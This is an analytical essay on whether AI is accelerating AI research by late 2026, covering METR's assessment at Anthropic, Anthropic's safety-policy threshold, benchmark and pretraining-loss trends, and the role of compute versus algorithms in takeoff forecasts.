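If AI already speeds up AI research a lot, full automation arrives sooner, and the speed-up is also evidence that progress afterwards will be quick. Early AGI and fast takeoff go together in this argument because both follow from AI being good at AI research, not from someone finding a missing insight.

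### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to estimate the early speed-up from limited evidence. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

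METR then sent a small team to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

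The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos could explain the data from public models, but that unreleased internal models make this explanation much harder to defend.

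*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered METR's reasons for attributing the current pace to AI, its analysis of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several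 plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

The public figure is also an average over a year. In that average, a single step up to a faster pace would look much the same as the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, but only the self-reinforcing acceleration would require a ratio above 1.

### How much faster the researchers must be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much faster algorithms must improve for overall progress to double. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra put the figure at 2.5 to 3 times, and widened it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

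Algorithmic progress depends on both research labour and experiments. If these are equally important and σ is 1, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in progress, so making progress two to three times as fast requires speeding up research labour four to nine times. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for autumn 2026 was a speed-up of about ten times, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day.

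Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since people can't observe how much they would have achieved without AI. The calculation also assumes a middle position in the dispute over experiments. If σ were close to zero, no amount of extra labour could have doubled progress without more experiments. So if METR's result is right about AI's contribution, it counts against the strictest form of the compute-bottleneck objection, though a bottleneck could still become serious later.

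Cotra wrote that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside researchers had projected, including in *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz judged that progress was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027. He was less surprised than many others, such as Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

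### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. The company reaches it if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also reaches it by making two years of progress in one, measured against the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. For this second test, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration, which is close to requiring that a exceed b.

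Anthropic's statements changed quickly as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, a judgement it based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

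The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company observes or expects a doubling. The rule makes sense because the research behind benchmark scores is already finished by the time the scores show a faster trend, so a company that waited for proof would always act late.

The observed evidence was also close to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra thought it had been by November.

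Outsiders can judge a decision based on expectations less easily than one based on measurements. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The day before the announcement, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing its research staff.

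## What the record to the end of 2026 shows about smoothness and compute

After GPT-3, many forecasters expected AGI soon because they thought that AI was improving smoothly and that computing power was driving the improvement. Either claim could be true without the other. Steadily improving algorithms would make AI better smoothly on the same chips, while a company that suddenly used a hundred times as many chips could improve it abruptly. By December 2026 there was enough evidence to check each claim separately.

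### How scoring can create a jump

The early argument about smoothness concerned emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance but larger ones did well. It defines an ability as emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring caused most of the jumps. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. When they re-marked GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, its scores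 improved steadily with model size.

Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. Each new model halves the loss per token:

| Model | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 7.9 | 0.005% |
| Second | 0.25 | 4.4 | 0.7% |
| Third | 0.125 | 2.4 | 8% |
| Fourth | 0.0625 | 1.2 | 29% |
| Fifth | 0.031 | 0.6 | 54% |

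On a test of 100 questions, the first two models could easily score zero. The third would then seem to have gained the ability suddenly, although each model improved on the previous one by the same proportion. Schaeffer and colleagues found that longer tests revealed some skill in small models that had seemed to have none.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" explains how test scores can jump even when the underlying skill improves gradually. This is less reassuring about takeoff, because an employer may have no use for an answer with one wrong digit, and then the pass-or-fail score is the one that matters.

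### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, had one of the steepest rises of 2026. The test puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

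Steady improvement could produce a rise like this. If a model started at 1% and its odds of success doubled every month, it would score 4% after two months, 14% after four, 39% after six and 72% after eight. Nobody has published monthly scores that would show whether progress followed such a path, but the two endpoints don't require a jump.

A model's score on a given benchmark also depends on the tester's setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than with the standard one.

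### Two straight lines

Broader measures have risen more evenly. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

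Epoch fitted the steeper line to models released up to June 2026. Extended to mid-September, the line gives a score of about 166, which is what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The index therefore stayed on its existing path between March and September, while models were starting to master ARC-AGI-3.

In September 2024 the line for reasoning models started about 4.7 points above the older one, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. That step is small compared with the jumps AI Impacts had looked for, which were equal to more than ten years of progress. The change in slope mattered much more. Going from the old line's level in September 2024 to a score of 166 took two years, and at the old pace it would have taken more than five.

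Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked their predictions against later ones. On three of four measures, the best predictor was two straight lines with a step between them, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times steeper. Several curves that steepen gradually also did well, so the data can't show whether AI progress sped up once or has been accelerating throughout.

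The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Other kinds of work may have improved more slowly.

One of those three was METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Understanding AI compares GPT-2, which could do tasks that take a programmer two seconds, with GPT-5, which could do tasks that take about three hours. The horizon rose about 5,400-fold from 2019 to 2025, doubling roughly every six months.

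The length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 123 days since 2023 (confidence interval 100 to 149 days), compared with every 183 days over the whole record, according to METR's February 2026 estimates as reported by *AGI Progress Journal*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the doubling time fell from roughly seven months to four. At the four-month rate, tasks become eight times as long each year, up from 3.3 times as long at the seven-month rate.

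Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that its steepest point had already passed. They also proposed a model with separate growth rates for basic ability and reasoning, which implied that progress would soon slow. In November, however, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure, which makes it harder to detect either a slowdown or a further acceleration.

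Individual models have still run ahead of the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as an example. Its title implies that Mythos was about six months early. Claude Fable 5, the best public model in June, was within a point of Epoch's trend line.

### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's data show a sharper bend. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss for OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason or follow instructions. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its codebase that it had kept out of training.

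GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

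Under the 2020 scaling laws, steady growth in compute should reduce loss by a smaller amount each year. If compute grows tenfold every year, loss falls by about 11% a year. From a starting loss of 0.99, the first three yearly falls would be 0.108, 0.096 and 0.085.

Anyone who extrapolated the old trend would have been badly wrong. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, had a loss of 0.902. At the old rate, getting from there to 0.76 would have taken more than six years, but OpenAI did it in little more than a year and a half. The loss fell over several models, so the change looks more like a steeper continuous path than a single jump. Only a few models lie on the steep part, so its slope is uncertain.

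The slow years may have been the unusual ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply its unused computing power and two years of ordinary research within a few months. On this account, the steep fall marks the end of a compute overhang.

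A rough calculation fits gw's account. If loss falls with the 0.05 power of compute, as in the 2020 equation, the growth in effective compute is the earlier loss divided by the later one, raised to the 20th power. By this estimate, effective compute grew only about 1.6-fold a year in the slow period and about 45-fold a year in the fast period. Over the whole fall from 0.99 to 0.76, it grew 200-fold in about four years, or just under fourfold a year, which isn't unusually fast. These figures are only a guide, because the exponent was measured on web text rather than OpenAI's code, and the equation ignores the part of the loss that no model can remove.

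Anthropic published a loss curve in December that included a sharp fall for an unreleased model from November, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's pretraining troubles can't explain that fall. One model is not much evidence of a trend, but it suggests that faster progress in pretraining is not confined to OpenAI.

Some of the bend could also come from the measurements. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had little held-out code to test on. Mowshowitz reports another concern, that the figures may not account for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and progress in 2024 would look slower than it was. That could exaggerate the contrast between the two periods, but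 it wouldn't produce a fall that began in 2026.

A lower loss also doesn't predict what a model will be able to do. Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, a gap Branwen had admitted in 2020. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

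### How much of the progress came from compute

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wanted to see loss plotted against training FLOP, which would help show whether larger training runs or better algorithms had lowered the loss.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in the capabilities of the company's models in recent years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

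backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A reply points out that "most" still allows the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

These figures allow an estimate of how much compute contributed. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2023, so a mid-2026 model at the 10^26 limit used only five times as much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, or about 340 times over three and a quarter years. At that rate, compute accounts for about 22% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. With Epoch's lower estimate of a threefold yearly gain, algorithms improved about 36-fold and compute accounts for 31%.

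Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 150 on Epoch's index, about 12 points above GPT-4.5's score from less than six months earlier.

Anthropic may not be typical. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also expected progress to accelerate as AI took over more research on algorithms, even if training runs didn't grow much.

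Training runs use only part of a company's computing power. Experiments need chips too, and Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So a company could use far more compute every year while the runs that produce its models stay about the same size.

Some algorithmic gains also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer with the larger budget would record a fourfold gain in algorithms, even though most of it needed the extra compute. Davidson thinks this barely weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, over which the size of their training runs changes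 little.

Compute has therefore mattered, but larger training runs have not been the main cause of recent progress, at least at Anthropic. This is consistent with forecasts based on effective compute, which includes algorithms by definition. But that definition also makes the forecasts hard to disprove, because almost any new method can count as a gain in efficiency. The evidence counts more against the simple scaling argument, in which the date of AGI depends mainly on how large a training run somebody can afford.

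### Whether reasoning training was a key insight

Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model for reaching correct answers after working through a problem. Kaplan's data, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces them, show how much it can add without a better base model. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
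| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 10 points more than GPT-4o. On Epoch's own index, o3 beat GPT-4o by about 18 points. That gain would have taken almost three years at the old pace, but OpenAI released the two models eleven months apart.

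Epoch AI has also described reasoning models as an improvement as large as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Progress after 2024 therefore depended partly on a new method, and anyone who expected pretraining alone to produce these gains by 2025 was wrong.

The older argument for fast takeoff required a key insight to remove a large part of the remaining difficulty of AGI and put its discoverer far ahead. Reasoning training, however, drew on reinforcement learning and step-by-step prompting, both of which researchers had used with language models before 2024. OpenAI's lead was also short. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview, and R1 scored about four points higher on Epoch's index. Most of the later gains came gradually, as developers used more reinforcement learning and gave models more computing time for each question.

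In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist proposed that reasoning training had sped up progress at OpenAI and Anthropic at different times. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic's acceleration was the same effect arriving later. This explanation would compete with METR's view that most of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI helping with research.

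But Anthropic had some of the benefit earlier. Its Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, in February 2025, so a late effect would have to come from greatly scaling up reinforcement learning rather than from discovering it.

Nobody can say what share of the remaining difficulty reasoning training removed, because nobody knows what score AGI would get. Suppose it would score 200. In September 2024 the old line stood at about 133, so AGI would have been 67 points away, or more than ten years at the old pace. The step up to the reasoning line closed only 7% of that gap. But at the faster pace the rest would take about four and a half years, so the new method would have brought AGI about six years closer without a large jump.

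The steeper line would also shorten takeoff. If an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks would score 170, going from there to 200 would take 4.7 years at the old pace and 2.1 years at the new one.
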